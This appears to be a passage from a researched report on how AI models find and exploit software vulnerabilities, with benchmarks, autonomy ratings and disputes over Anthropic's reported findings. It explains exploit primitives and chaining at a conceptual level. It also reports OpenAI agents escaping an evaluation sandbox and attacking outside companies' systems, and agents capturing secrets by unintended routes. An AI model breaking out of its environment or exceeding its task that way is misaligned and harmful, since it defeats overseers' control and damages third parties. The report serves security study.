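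Anthropic used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May 22 it had reported 23,019 suspected flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Based on a sample that people had checked, Anthropic estimated that nearly 3,900 would prove to be real and that serious. One of the flaws was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. Before the developers fixed it, the flaw would have let an attacker forge the certificate that proves a website's identity and set up a convincing copy of a bank's site.

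By then maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported, and some had asked it to slow down.

### OpenAI, Google and models anyone can download

OpenAI runs a similar programme with Trail of Bits. *Patch the Planet* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the programme's first weeks, when engineers worked on 19 open-source projects using the model GPT-5.5-Cyber. They found hundreds of security issues and checked each one by hand before reporting it, because the model also raised many false alarms. According to Lbath and colleagues, the programme had reported 2,118 flaws by November.

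Two of its methods go beyond asking a model to read a file. One is large-scale variant analysis, in which the system extracts the pattern behind each flaw in published CVE records and searches other projects for the same pattern. The prompt includes the exploit text. Trail of Bits found the models especially good at this method.

The other method is differential testing, which gives the same input to several programs that implement the same protocol. If they respond differently, at least one of them may be wrong. This can reveal logic flaws that never cause a crash, and no one has to write down the rule that the program breaks. Engineers used to spend weeks or months writing the code that connects the programs to a common test, but the team had a model write it and got results within days.

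OpenAI's models also searched operating systems and browsers. In OpenBSD, they found a 23-year-old use-after-free bug that could give an ordinary user full control of the machine. A broader search of FreeBSD, a related system, led to 34 confirmed vulnerabilities. In Chrome's JavaScript engine, OpenAI's researchers found five exploitable flaws, three of which Google fixed within days of their entering the code.

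GPT-5.5 found a flaw in Firefox during a safety evaluation. Mozilla patched it two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest, and five of the six teams that had planned to attack Firefox withdrew. Their plans presumably depended on the flaw, which would mean that several groups had found it independently.

Google has published far fewer flaws than Anthropic. Lbath and colleagues count 87 reports on Big Sleep's public tracker by the end of October 2026, 82 of them fixed. Google's CodeMender, an agent that writes patches, had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects by October 2025. OpenAI began the Defense Factory, a patching service for partners, around September 2026.

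By autumn 2026, people were also using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to find flaws. TechSpot (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, helped uncover more than 1,000 critical vulnerabilities in open-source projects, including the Linux kernel.

### How much the agents do alone

A company can call a system autonomous when a person prepares every target for it. To compare such claims, Lbath and colleagues, several of whom work at the US standards agency NIST, rate systems on a scale modelled on the one for self-driving cars:

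- **A0:** the system does nothing.
- **A1:** it advises a person, who does all the work.
- **A2:** it carries out particular steps that a person specifies.
- **A3:** it plans and runs the whole task, but a person sets up each target or helps when it gets stuck.
- **A4:** it completes the task on a given target without help.
- **A5:** it chooses its own targets and works across many of them for long periods.

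A system keeps its level if people check its results afterwards, but the level counts only if most of the flaws it reports prove real. The researchers call a system "capable" if it meets that standard and "expert" if its reports are right about as often as an expert's, or about 90% of the time if nobody has measured the experts' accuracy. A system earns a higher grade if it achieves expert results in code that specialists and fuzzers have examined for years.

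In early 2024, models performed single steps such as writing fuzz harnesses, which is A2. Big Sleep and other agents that could plan a whole search reached A3 later that year. For the higher levels, the researchers also recorded when the first publicly available and open-weight systems caught up in discovery:

| Level in discovery | First system | First public system | First open-weight system |
|---|---|---|---|
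| A4, capable | June 2025 (XBOW) | November 2025 | April 2026 (Kimi K2.5) |
| A4, expert | August 2025 (an agent for Android apps) | May 2026 (Aikido Attack) | October 2026 (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |
| A4, expert in heavily audited code | May 2026 (Mythos Preview) | not yet shown | not yet shown |
| A5, capable | July 2026 (agents under test at OpenAI) | not yet shown | not yet shown |

The A5 entry describes an accident. During an evaluation, OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown flaw to leave their test environment. They then found and exploited other unknown flaws in outside companies' systems over days to weeks, without anyone directing them.

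Public systems reached the capable grade of A4 about 5 months after the first system, and open-weight models about 10 months after it. At the expert grade, the lags were about 9 and 14 months. Some of these figures depend heavily on a single source. Excluding the earliest evidence at either end could shrink the 9-month lag to less than a week.

The lags also include the time it took someone to use a model on real software and publish the result, so the models themselves probably spread faster than the lags suggest. On twelve security benchmarks, open-weight models match the scores of closed ones after about 8 months. GLM-5.3 appeared four months after Mythos Preview reached its partners, and did almost as well on a test of exploiting browser flaws. Restricting a model therefore delays the spread of its abilities by months. Even perfect filtering of exploit text would delay it by only months,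 unless the developers of open-weight models filtered it too.

The dates are somewhat uncertain, partly because Claude models read and scored most of the evidence, although two of the researchers reviewed every step that went into the final timeline. In a first trial, the two agreed with the models on only 10 of 16 ratings. After they clarified the rules and had everything scored again, they agreed on 15 of 16. XBOW's staff had reviewed its reports before submitting them, and if that case is excluded, A4 begins in August 2025. The date for heavily audited code may be too late, since AISLE was finding flaws in OpenSSL nine months earlier.

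### What they missed

A second search of the same program gives some idea of what the first one missed. Opus 4.6 went through nearly 6,000 Firefox files and found 22 vulnerabilities. About two months later, Firefox 150 contained fixes for 271 more. Mozilla may have searched other files too, and some of the flaws may have been new, but bugs that were 15 or 20 years old were already in the code during the first search.

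Mythos Preview did not find everything either. About 78 of the bugs that Mozilla fixed in April came from outside reports or from fuzzing and other internal methods. Some of these bugs may have been in code that the agents had not reached, and some outside reporters may have used language models too. Mozilla says it has not yet found all of Firefox's hidden flaws. AISLE's system had been searching OpenSSL for months when the April release fixed two flaws that AISLE did not claim to have found.

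Mozilla's engineers read the agents' logs and found many attempts to escape Firefox's sandbox by altering prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour. In earlier years, researchers had escaped by altering the prototypes that Firefox's privileged code relied on. Instead of fixing each case separately, Mozilla had frozen those prototypes so that nothing could change them, which caused the agents' attempts to fail.

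## Can agents turn an unknown flaw into a working exploit?

Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills, and language models learned to find flaws first. In early 2026 Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox but could exploit hardly any of them. By April Mythos Preview could do both, sometimes against browsers and operating systems with all their defences enabled. Writing about exploits may matter more for exploitation than for discovery, because many of the ways past a modern browser's defences are specialist tricks that their inventors have published.

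### From a crash to control

In the simplest version of the chat server, the byte after the nickname buffer records whether the user is an administrator, so one surplus byte is enough for an exploit. Attackers rarely find such a convenient layout. Suppose the eight bytes after the buffer instead hold the memory address of the user's profile text. A 24-byte nickname overwrites this address. If the surplus bytes are random, the server tries to read the profile from an address that doesn't exist and crashes.

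An attacker who chooses the bytes, and therefore the address, can do more than cause a crash. A request to view the profile now makes the server send back whatever is stored at that address, such as somebody's password. A request to edit the profile makes the server write the new text there. Exploit developers call reusable abilities like this controlled read and controlled write primitives, and build the rest of an attack from them.

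Defences make each step of an exploit harder. With address randomization, an attacker who can write anywhere in memory still doesn't know where anything is. If the server can't run code placed among its data, the attacker has to reuse code the server already contains. And if the server runs in a sandbox, an attacker who fully controls the server still has access to little else.

A single flaw often lets an attacker only read memory or only write to it, so attackers chain several. Carlini and colleagues give the example of the Linux kernel, which is loaded at a random position in memory. An attacker can use one flaw to read memory and find the kernel's position, and another to change the record of their own privileges.

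### No exploit to copy

Heelan (2026), in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, tested agents on a flaw in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter. Heelan's Opus 4.5 agent had discovered the flaw and nobody had written an exploit for it, so the agents in the test could not have seen one in their training data.

He set up six scenarios with different defences, constraints and goals. In some, the agent had to open a shell, and in others, write a file or connect back to an attacker's machine. He ran agents built on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 ten times each, with up to 30 million tokens per run (about $30 for Opus 4.5). Together they wrote more than 40 different exploits. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 in four. Most scenarios took less than an hour.

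Both agents turned the flaw into ways to read and change the program's memory. They worked out how by reading the source code, running a debugger and experimenting.

The hardest task was to write specified text to a file. Heelan had removed QuickJS's built-in file functions. A sandbox prevented the exploit from opening a shell, and a hardware protection blocked the usual way of chaining together pieces of existing code. GPT-5.2 instead chained seven function calls through the routine that cleans up when a program exits. The run took just over three hours and cost about $50, or about $150 counting the agents that ran alongside it.

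Exploits are easy to check automatically. A JavaScript program in QuickJS can't normally open a network connection, so if a program opens one, the exploit has worked. An attacker can also develop the exploit on a private copy of the target, where failed attempts use up only tokens. Heelan concludes that an organization's supply of exploits will soon depend on how many tokens it can use, not on how many hackers it employs. QuickJS alone is weak evidence for such a broad forecast, and Heelan points out that it has roughly a tenth as much code as the interpreters in Chrome and Firefox.

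### Fifty crashes in Firefox

Anthropic tested whether its models could exploit flaws in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147. Opus 4.6 had found these flaws, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 148. In several hundred attempts, Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits only twice.

Anthropic then turned the task into a formal test of Mythos Preview. *Firefox 147*, from a set of notes on the model's system card (the safety document that accompanies a model), describes the design. The model received 50 categories of crash, with examples, and a container holding the engine. It had to write an exploit that read a secret and copied it elsewhere. The engine ran without the browser's process sandbox or its other layered defences, so a successful exploit did not amount to taking over a real copy of Firefox.

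Mythos Preview wrote a working exploit in 181 of 250 trials (72%), with five trials for each category of crash. In another 29, it gained control of a processor register, which is a step towards running code of its choice. Its lead over Opus 4.6 was much smaller when it only had to trigger flaws. On CyberGym, a benchmark in which models reproduce 1,507 known flaws, Mythos Preview scored 0.83 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.67, according to *Section 3* of the same notes. A test that counted only crashes would therefore have missed most of the difference between them.

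Some critics say that a few flaws account for most of Anthropic's successes. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) dismissed the company's claims as mostly marketing hype once "the two well-known and fixed exploits are removed". The comment gives no figures, but the design of the Firefox test means that successes could have been concentrated in a few flaws. Each category of crash was the starting point for only five trials, so 181 successes would have required at least 37 exploitable categories if every agent had kept to the crash it started with. But the model received all fifty categories, so an agent could have switched from a hopeless crash to a promising one.

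The figure of 181 therefore counts successful runs, which could have exploited far fewer flaws. If two flaws account for most of the successes, Mythos Preview is good at picking and exploiting the easiest flaws, but may do much worse with a typical one. That would still be useful to an attacker, who needs only one working exploit. Reliance on easy flaws also wouldn't explain the gap between the models, since Opus 4.6 had discovered the same flaws and could presumably have chosen the easy ones too.

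### Ten takeovers in 7,000 runs

In the QuickJS and Firefox tests, agents started from a flaw that somebody had already found. Anthropic's internal test on about 7,000 entry points into open-source projects required them to find the flaw as well. It grades the worst crash a model can cause on a five-tier scale, from a basic crash at tier 1 to a complete hijack of control flow at tier 5, where the attacker decides what code the program runs next.

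Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 each reached tier 3 once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached tiers 3 and 4 a few times and tier 5, full takeover, on ten targets. All ten were fully patched, so no published fix had pointed to the flaws.

The model achieved ten hijacks in 7,000 runs, or only one in 700, and they made up fewer than 2% of its crashes. But each entry point got a single run, whereas an attacker could make many attempts on one target, or try thousands of targets and pursue any where the attack worked.

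### Where models get stuck

By spring 2026, the strongest models scored close to the maximum on many older security benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group, points out that this made it hard to see how much better Mythos Preview was at writing exploits. Two harder benchmarks appeared in May.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measured how far models get in exploiting 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. For each flaw, the agent receives a short description and the patch that fixed it, but no input that triggers the flaw. V8's own sandbox, which confines a web page's JavaScript objects to one region of memory, stays on.

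The benchmark divides exploitation into 16 abilities, and ordinary code checks each one. To test a claimed read, for example, the grader puts a random number in memory and sees whether the exploit can return it. It repeats the check with different memory layouts, so an exploit with a fixed address written into it fails. Each model made three attempts per flaw, with up to 300 turns each. The table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which five of the nine models reached each stage at least once:

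| Stage | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.7 | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 | 38 |
| Trigger the flaw | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 | 13 |
| Gain a primitive inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 | 3 |
| Locate or reach memory outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Redirect the program | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run code of the attacker's choice | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

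Most models could trigger many of the flaws, and the better public ones could often gain an exploit primitive, but the sandbox stopped nearly all of them. More turns would probably not have helped much, because many of the failed runs stalled long before the turn limit. On the flaws that Mythos Preview fully exploited, it usually had read and write primitives inside the sandbox by turn 60 and began running its own code between turns 110 and 200. Its attempts cost $204 on average, compared with $51 for GPT-5.5. With OpenAI's own coding tool instead of the standard harness, GPT-5.5 also exploited one flaw to run its own code.

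Lee and Brumley repeated the test with prompts that urged a model to continue when it stopped early and warned it when turns were running low. Mythos Preview then fully exploited 16 flaws instead of 18. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026), Anthropic's report on both new benchmarks, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues count 21 different flaws that it exploited across the two versions of the test. That would mean it exploited only 13 of them in both, so luck played a considerable part in which flaws it exploited.

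### With the defences on

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. The team included researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For each flaw, the agent gets a description and an input that triggers it, and has two hours to run code that the target should not allow. It proves success by retrieving a secret. Another agent then reads the record of the attempt and rejects the exploit if it used a different flaw or reproduced a known public exploit.

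The main test ran with the standard defences off. The researchers then switched the defences on and repeated the tasks that a model had solved:

| Model | Defences | Ordinary programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | Total (898) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | off | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 |
| | on | 25 | 17 | 3 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | off | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 |
| | on | 10 | 3 | 8 | 21 |
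| GPT-5.4 | off | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 |
| | on | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

None of the other models solved more than 15 tasks, and none of their exploits worked with the defences on. The defences stopped most exploits but not all. Mythos Preview got instructions that the other models did not, so its lead over GPT-5.5 is not an exact measure of the difference in their abilities.

The totals understate what the models can do. Some of the 898 flaws may be impossible to exploit, and nobody knows how many. When Wang and colleagues extended the time limit to six hours, Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after the second hour, while Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about 30 minutes.

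GPT-5.5's results on two benchmarks also show that exploiting flaws is much harder than triggering them. In *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026), it triggered 58% of 344 known flaws in V8, Firefox's engine and the Linux kernel. In ExploitGym, it exploited 13% of the V8 and kernel flaws with the defences off, even though the benchmark supplies the triggering input.

Agents also captured secrets by routes the organizers had not intended. Mythos Preview did this in 69 further tasks and GPT-5.5 in 90. Usually the agent noticed a more powerful flaw near the one it was studying. Occasionally it decided the assigned flaw was useless and searched the program for another. The software versions were old, so the models may already have known about some of the flaws.

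Wang and colleagues ran the main test with the companies' safety filters off. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 was blocked before it used any tools in 88% of tasks and made no progress towards an exploit in the rest. Such filters block access to the ability without removing it from the model, so they offer little protection once anyone can download the weights.

### What Mythos Preview could not exploit

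Anthropic also had Mythos Preview attack unknown flaws in fully hardened systems. Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen cases in which it chained two, three or four flaws in the Linux kernel to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine. It also found many Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network. After several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of these remotely, because of the kernel's layered defences. (It did take over FreeBSD remotely, but there the usual defences happened not to cover the flawed code.)

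Mythos Preview also failed to build a working exploit for a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps customers apart when they share a computer in a data centre. The flaw lets a program inside one virtual machine write to the host computer's memory where it shouldn't, so an attacker could still easily crash the host.

Other agents have also struggled with kernels. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) tested three coding agents on 45 tasks based on known flaws in Linux and Windows. The agents could cause crashes but failed to arrange the kernel's memory to turn a crash into the required primitive. Wang and colleagues suggest several reasons. All the programs on a machine share the kernel's memory, which makes its layout hard to predict. Many kernel flaws depend on timing that the attacker can't fully control. A crash leaves little information about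 what went wrong.

Mythos Preview did better with Linux flaws when it could choose them. From a list of 100 known flaws from 2024 and 2025 that Anthropic gave it, it selected 40 that looked exploitable and wrote exploits that gained full control for more than half of them. In ExploitGym, where it could not choose the flaws and had only two hours, it exploited 12 of 193 with the defences off.

Outsiders could check few of Anthropic's claims about unknown flaws when it announced them, because more than 99% of the flaws still had no patch. The company published cryptographic fingerprints of several reports and exploits so that it could later prove it already had them. People also helped with some of the most impressive attacks. In several browsers, Mythos Preview found and combined the necessary primitives without help, but Anthropic's researchers then worked with it to extend one of these exploits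 into a web page that let an attacker write to the operating system's kernel.

### An open-weight model catches up

In May 2026, open-weight models were far behind. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 exploited 4 of ExploitGym's 898 flaws, and in *ExploitBench* it never got past V8's sandbox. In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview in the browser test that Lbath and colleagues cite.

According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically for security work and held back its weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards. Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for exploitation. Deliberate training could make filtering exploit text from training data less effective. A computer can check whether an exploit works, so a developer could reward a model's successful attempts, and the model could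 improve without reading any more write-ups.

### Known tricks or new work?

Agents may mainly be recombining well-documented exploit techniques. The blog post *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* attributes their skill to the contest write-ups, research papers and conference talks they have learned from. Much of the evidence fits this view. None of the QuickJS exploits broke a defence in a new way, and Heelan explains that they used known gaps in the defences, as human exploit developers usually do. In ExploitGym, agents escaped V8's sandbox by known methods. The public models in *ExploitBench* did best on a family of flaws where the route from flaw to primitive is short and documented. If agents depend on this published material, a model trained without it would lack the techniques they combine into attacks.

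On the other hand, someone still has to assemble the parts for each target, and no document could have told the agents how to do this for an unknown flaw in QuickJS. Heelan had never seen GPT-5.2's solution to the hardest task before and found no description of it online, though he suspects some contest players and professionals know the trick.

Lee, who co-wrote *ExploitBench*, describes a clearer case in remarks that Cheng and colleagues quote. Existing public exploits for one of the V8 flaws worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Its exploit used a plan that Lee had once discussed privately with the author of an earlier exploit, and that they had dismissed as too complex. Lee wrote that the model carried out the plan "without any publicly available information on this specific exploit technique". Although the model could have read the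 earlier exploits, it couldn't have copied the plan from them.

Two other results involve flaws that became known after the models' training cutoffs. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.4 received an input that crashed only a test build of V8. The release build treated it as a harmless error. The agent worked out what caused the crash, found a variation that read the wrong memory in the release build, and used that, step by step, to run its own code. It could no longer do this when the researchers turned the defences back on.

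Cheng and colleagues tested Anthropic's models on 12 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. Thieves had robbed the real contracts after the models' training cutoffs. The models had eight attempts per contract to find the flaw and steal the money in a simulation. Only Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12, taking a simulated total of about $35 million.

The agents in these cases worked out the attack on each target themselves, but any of them could have used general techniques from their training data. Those techniques are few compared with the flaws they apply to. The 2011 exploit generator needed only four attack recipes and about 20 code fragments. Removing general techniques from the training data might therefore weaken a model more than removing reports of individual flaws. But a short list of techniques fits easily in a prompt, and filtering the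 training data did not stop O'Brien and colleagues' biology models from using information supplied in a prompt.

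## How many reported findings are real, new and the agent's own work?

A working exploit leaves little doubt that a flaw is real, but most findings are only written reports, sometimes with a crash attached. A large number of such reports shows little about an agent's ability unless the flaws are real, nobody had already reported them, and the agent did most of the searching.

### Real according to whom?

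If an agent sends the chat server's developers ten reports and they confirm seven, its precision (the share of reports that are real) is 70%. Lbath and colleagues rate systems by precision because people can check every report but don't know how many flaws a system missed. An agent can therefore score well by reporting only the findings it is most confident in.

They count a finding as real if the party that receives it agrees, whether that is the maintainer, the vendor or an independent reviewer. The figures that they and Anthropic give vary enormously:

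| Reports | Number judged | Confirmed | Who judged them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to curl, 2025 | – | about 5% | curl's developers |
| XBOW's agent, to June 2025 | 886 | 72% | bug bounty programmes on HackerOne |
| Mythos Preview in open-source code, to May 2026 | 1,752 | 90.6% | mostly six security firms that Anthropic engaged |
| Aikido Attack, a commercial agent, May 2026 | – | 96% | a security firm |
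| Anthropic's models in open-source code, to November 2026 | 6,376 | 94.2% | the same six firms |
| Sent to wolfSSL, 2026 | – | 97% | wolfSSL |

The curl figure covers reports sent to the project, where anyone could submit a chatbot's output unchecked. XBOW's staff reviewed its reports before submitting them to HackerOne, a platform where companies invite outsiders to look for flaws. The 72% excludes the 174 of XBOW's 1,060 reports that were still open. Including them would lower the figure to 60% if all were false, or raise it to 77% if all were real.

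The firms that check findings for Anthropic try to reproduce each one and decide whether the bug is real. Anthropic counts a real bug as valid even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainers are unlikely to fix it, for example because an attacker can't normally reach the code. It says that a firm can be wrong and that the number of patches is a more reliable measure.

Mythos Preview had itself rated the 1,752 findings high or critical. According to Anthropic, reviewers agreed with that rating for only 62.4% of them. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), a review for the security-data company VulnCheck, found a wider gap between Claude and maintainers. Among findings that both had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two categories, compared with 51.3% for maintainers.

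An oracle can confirm that a bug is real without showing that it matters for security. For example, Anthropic's 112 valid Firefox reports yielded only 22 vulnerabilities.

Precision also depends on how common flaws are in the code. Suppose an agent examines 1,000 functions, reports half of the flawed ones and wrongly reports 1% of the sound ones. If 100 functions are flawed, it makes 50 correct reports and 9 false ones, a precision of 85%. If only 5 are flawed, the same agent makes two or three correct reports and about ten false ones, a precision of about 20%.

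### What curl's developers received

People have fuzzed and audited curl for years, so one would expect only a small share of the flaws reported in it to be real. Lbath and colleagues write that in 2025 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, found that most reports written by language models were invalid. In January 2026 Stenberg wrote about the end of the project's bug bounty, which had paid people for finding flaws.

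By May the reports had improved. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a large number of good reports from researchers who used AI effectively. Over the previous eight to ten months, AI tools from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI had also led to 200 to 300 bug fixes and probably a dozen or more CVE records.

Someone with access to Mythos Preview then ran it on curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent Stenberg the results, which listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours' work, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Three others were shortcomings that curl already documents, and the last was an ordinary bug. Precision for the five was therefore 20% for vulnerabilities and 40% for bugs of any kind. The report also listed about twenty bugs that the model had not classified as security problems, and Stenberg found very few false alarms among them.

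Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos Preview was mainly marketing, and saw no evidence that the model found more advanced flaws than earlier tools had. The comparison put Mythos Preview at a disadvantage because, as Stenberg acknowledged, those tools had already removed the easier bugs. Stenberg also stressed that curl is only one project.

According to the scan's notes, the agent used curl's own list of past vulnerabilities to look for variants of them. Filtering such lists out of the training data would not have kept the agent from using this one, because it could read the list during the search. Stenberg adds that AI tools have so far found new instances of familiar kinds of mistakes, but no new kinds.

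In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends findings directly to projects that ask for them, without human review. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) attributes another batch of curl reports to it. Curl had received 45 reports from Anthropic and published 34. Its developers decided that 19 of those were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and had yet to decide on nine. They therefore confirmed 24% of the reports they had decided on, far below the 94.2% that Anthropic's firms confirmed. The firms reviewed a different selection of findings, drawn from many projects, and counted real bugs that a maintainer might not call vulnerabilities.

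Yet DIGIT's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Excels at Finding Flaws. Fixes?* (2026) reports that Stenberg also credited Anthropic with a significant flaw that curl fixed that month. Good reports also take time to read. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) notes that since October 26 curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only in public, because of the "avalanche" it was receiving.

### New when found, old when reported

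A flaw can be unknown when an agent finds it but known by the time anyone reports it. Suppose an agent finds the nickname flaw on March 1, the server's developers fix it on March 20 without announcing it, and the agent's operators report it on April 15. The report doesn't help the developers, but the discovery was new on March 1, when there was no advisory the model could have read.

Delays of this kind have affected Anthropic's findings. Garrity counted 18 flaws that projects had patched before Anthropic reported them. In an earlier review, VulnCheck described an OpenSSL flaw that AISLE had found and supplied a fix for well before Anthropic reported it.

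Outsiders can check some of the dates against the cryptographic fingerprints that Anthropic publishes of its findings. But the date beside each fingerprint comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed the fingerprint. Outsiders can be sure only that a finding existed by the time Anthropic published its fingerprint, and Anthropic publishes fingerprints in infrequent batches.

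Several parties can also find the same flaw independently. At the rate of 5.7% a year estimated in 2017, others would rediscover about 1.4% of privately held flaws within a 90-day disclosure window. Lbath and colleagues describe a flaw in the programming language PHP that three parties reported within six weeks in October 2026, and attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed secrecy period ended. Linux's maintainers now ask finders to treat any bug discovered with a language model as public. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cites a rising rate of rediscovery as a reason for its shorter deadlines but gives no figure.

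Between September and November, the number of duplicates in Anthropic's public ledger rose from 2 to more than 1,600. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck took the increase as much stronger evidence that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic waited, as it had warned, but these duplicates don't show that anyone else found them. Anthropic may mark an entry as withdrawn if somebody else had already reported the flaw, but it also uses that label for other reasons, so the 419 withdrawn entries don't give a rediscovery rate either.

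The duplicates still reflect badly on Anthropic's checking. Anthropic had already reported many of these bugs itself, so some maintainers had to read about the same bug more than once.

### How much of the search was the agent's?

People can help an agent by choosing the program, pointing to the right code, steering the search and throwing out bad reports afterwards. Throwing out bad reports raises the share of correct reports that maintainers see, but it does not help the agent find vulnerabilities. Pointing to the right code can help a great deal, and both Big Sleep in SQLite and o3 in Linux had this help. Anthropic's model, by contrast, ranked OpenBSD's files itself.

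Two companies have used this distinction to question how special Mythos Preview is. According to Epoch AI, AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognizing a flaw in code is easier than finding it in a whole operating system. A model that flags every function as suspicious would recognize every flaw, so a fair test would also need to include corrected versions of the same code.

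In *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, Vidoc Security tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on five published and patched cases, with three runs per model on each. The prompt named the file that contained the flaw. The model then divided the file into pieces, and a separate agent examined each piece and was allowed to read the rest of the project.

| Flaw | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
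|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD, overflow in network code | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Botan, accepting an untrusted certificate | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| OpenBSD, TCP gap list | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| FFmpeg, slice numbers | partial | partial |
| wolfSSL, forged certificates | partial | partial |

The FreeBSD flaw closely resembles the nickname one. The code copies up to 400 bytes into the last 96 bytes of a buffer without checking the length. Botan, an encryption library, accepted a certificate as trusted if its name and key identifier matched those of a trusted one, without checking that the two certificates were identical. This flaw produces no memory error to detect. The best wolfSSL run identified a missing check in the right function but described the wrong problem. It flagged the length of a hash, a short fingerprint of data, but the actual flaw was that the library accepted the wrong type of hash for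 a key.

Three runs are a small sample, since a model that finds a flaw only 37% of the time would still succeed in all three about 5% of the time. Vidoc also sells security tools and argues that customers need such tools more than access to a restricted model. But Opus 4.6 came out two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview's discoveries, so its training data is unlikely to have included them.

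Critics of such replications object that showing a model the right code removes most of the search. Naming the file did save Vidoc most of the cost. It paid less than $30 to scan a file, while scanning 1,000 files the same way would cost up to $30,000, and Anthropic's whole OpenBSD search cost just under $20,000. A company or a well-funded criminal group could still afford the full search.

The objection is a weaker reason to doubt the model's ability to understand the code. Anthropic's scaffold also started each agent on one file, so an agent given the right file had much the same task as Vidoc's agents. Vidoc narrowed the task further by assigning each agent only part of the file, but the model chose the parts.

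The lack of data on false alarms is a bigger gap in the evidence. Vidoc reports how often its agents found the known flaw, but not how often they reported flaws that don't exist. The model divided the FreeBSD file into 42 pieces and the Botan file into 24. At about 30 pieces per file and one agent per piece, searching 1,000 files would take 30,000 agents. If one in a hundred raised a false alarm, someone would have to reject 300 reports, and AddressSanitizer couldn't help with flaws like Botan's.

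Epoch AI considers Mythos Preview a clear advance in writing exploits but can't tell how much better it is at discovery on a fixed budget, because Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in usage credits. The model's main advantages in discovery may be fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. In Anthropic's internal test, the nearest thing to an equal comparison, Mythos Preview found roughly twice as many crashes as Opus 4.6 with one run per entry point.

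### One programme, many totals

A single search can produce very different headline numbers, depending on the stage at which somebody counts. Anthropic gives these totals for its open-source work up to November 2, 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
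| Patched | 629 |

A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected flaw that a model produced, before anyone checked it, so news reports that call all 37,966 "vulnerabilities" overstate the count. The 94.2% precision can't be assumed for the unreviewed candidates either, because Anthropic gives priority to the findings that look most serious. Not every finding went through the table's stages in order. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reported findings straight to maintainers without an outside review, while many that the firms had confirmed were still waiting. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) attributes the delay to a shortage of people to validate findings.

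VulnCheck argued that the project had failed, citing the ledger in which Anthropic tracks individual findings. Only 217 of the ledger's 7,349 entries were marked "fixed", and those 217 were 0.6% of all candidates. VulnCheck also pointed out that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 candidates in two months but only 15 fixes.

Those figures are accurate, but they understate the number of patches. Anthropic's separate total of patched findings rose from 421 in Garrity's September review to 629 in November. The 412 patched findings without the status "fixed" are presumably among the 4,866 that the ledger still lists as disclosed. The 629 patched findings are 12% of the 5,087 reported, about twice the share in Anthropic's figures for May (97 of 1,596).

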